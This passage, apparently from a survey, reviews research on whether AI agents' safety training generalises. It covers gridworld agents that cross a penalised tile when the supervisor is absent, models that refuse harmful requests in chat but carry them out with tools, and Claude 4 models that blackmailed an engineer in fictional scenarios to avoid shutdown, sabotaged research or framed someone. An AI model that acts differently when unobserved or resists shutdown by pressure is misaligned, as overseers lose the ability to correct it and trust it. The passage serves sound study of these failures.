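In the absent supervisor environment, the 30-point penalty for crossing the tile always lowers the hidden score, but it lowers the reward only in the half of episodes where the supervisor is present. An agent that always crosses therefore has a hidden score 15 points below its reward on average.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
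| 7 billion parameters (two of three runs) | about 25 | about 10 |
| 14 billion parameters | about 40 | about 25 |

The smaller model's scores fit an agent that always crosses, even when it loses 30 points for doing so. The larger model earned close to the maximum reward, so it must have gone round the tile under supervision. Its hidden score is 15 points lower, which is what an agent loses if it crosses whenever the supervisor is away. It seems to have learned the same policy as A2C and Rainbow did in 2017. The gap is 15 points in both rows on these rounded figures, although Çağatan and Zhao write that it narrows at 14 billion parameters.

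The researchers attribute the failure to a lack of exploration, since the model finds the short path at once and never tries the safe one. They tried several remedies on smaller models, including step-by-step credit for good moves, a prompt that encourages exploration, and a history of ten steps instead of two. None changed the outcome. A bonus for varied output had no effect at a low setting and made the model incoherent at a higher one.

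Poor exploration could explain why an agent crosses under supervision, where the safe path would earn more, but not why it crosses when the supervisor is away. The short path earns more reward then, and an agent that explored thoroughly would discover this. The 14-billion-parameter run stopped before it converged because of cost, but longer training on the same reward would be unlikely to close the gap.

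The experiment is also a poor test of whether a model can learn to associate a penalty with the concept of harm. The tile is an unexplained symbol in the prompt, and nothing suggests that crossing it hurts anyone. A better test would describe the tile as something like a bed of seedlings, penalise the model for trampling it only when the gardener is present, and compare the results with those for the unexplained symbol.

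### From refusing in words to refusing in action

Companies train the models they deploy with a mixture of methods, including demonstrations of good behaviour, so a failure in such a model can't be attributed to penalties alone. But studies of these models address a closely related question, whether safety training in one setting carries over to another. Much of that training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests in conversation. An agent also makes *tool calls*, messages that trigger actions such as sending an email or deleting a file.

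*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts and found that they often refused a request in chat but carried it out when they had a tool. In the worst case, the model carried out 66 per cent of the requests it had refused in chat. In four of the five models, the internal signal behind chat refusals was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe tool calls in four of the models, so a weak signal was only part of the cause.

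Training on refusals can carry over to harmful tool calls, however. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained models to refuse in plain text, with no tool calls in the training data, and tested them on 296 harmful behaviours that the training had not covered. Harmful tool calls fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 in Hermes-3 and 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. In the successful runs, the models still handled the harmless requests in the test. But the study used one seed per model, other runs were inconclusive, and the paper concludes that this training is not a reliable way to control tool use.

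### Teaching the action or the reason

The most detailed study of this kind comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the safety training at that time, nearly all of which consisted of conversations without tools, had been enough for chat but had not prepared the models to act on their own.

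They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Amounts of text are given in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
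| Similar scenarios in which the AI also discusses its ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of the right action in nearly the same situation helped surprisingly little. Training on advice to users facing a dilemma worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about similar scenarios, even though the AI takes no action in the advice. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. These results are the strongest evidence here that a language model can learn something more general than a list of forbidden acts.

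A low rate of misbehaviour in the scenarios a model was trained on could be misleading. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training included the broader methods. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios like those in the test makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

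Irrelevant details also affected safety. Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Some of its good behaviour seems to have depended on the character that Anthropic had trained, much as the larger gridworld model's caution depended on the supervisor.

Most of these experiments trained the model to imitate examples, without penalties, though Kutasov and colleagues say that reinforcement learning on the same prompts had similar effects. One experiment did use reinforcement learning. It started from conversations in which users make harmful requests, then added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to some of them. The requests stayed the same and the tools were of no use for them, but the additions had a small but significant effect: the model improved faster on the blackmail and sabotage scenarios. More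 varied training helped the model generalise, as randomly placed coins did in CoinRun.

### What else comes with the lesson

Broad generalisation can also make a model worse. *ClawSafety* (2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues trained models on narrow tasks such as writing insecure code, and that the models then misbehaved in unrelated ways. So a designer can't assume that a language model will generalise the intended lesson from a narrow task.

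*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes models built to show how reinforcement learning can select unwanted behaviour. The researchers first trained a model on transcripts from several policies, each specifying how to behave on each kind of task. Reinforcement learning then favoured whichever policy earned the most reward on the training tasks. For example, one policy might refuse dangerous commands everywhere and complete 80 per cent of the training tasks, while another completes 90 per cent but refuses dangerous commands only in those tasks. Training would favour the second policy, even with a penalty for dangerous commands in the training tasks, because neither policy would incur the penalty. The models are deliberately artificial, so they show that such a failure is possible but not how often it happens.

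Safe behaviour may also be harder to carry over to new tasks than unsafe behaviour. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The agents included a simulated drone and a LLaMA-3.2 language model using customer-management software. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks. A plausible reason is that a safe teacher's actions depend on the hazards as well as the task, so the agent has more to learn from the same number of examples.

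A language model trained to act safely may keep much of that safety through later training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) first trained agents to handle legitimate but risky requests safely and then trained them to be more helpful. After the second stage, 84 per cent of the safety gains remained, although the researchers had expected to lose most of them. Forgetting was much milder than in the deep Q-networks that Lipton and colleagues studied, which went back to falling off the hill as they kept training, but the tasks and training methods were very different.
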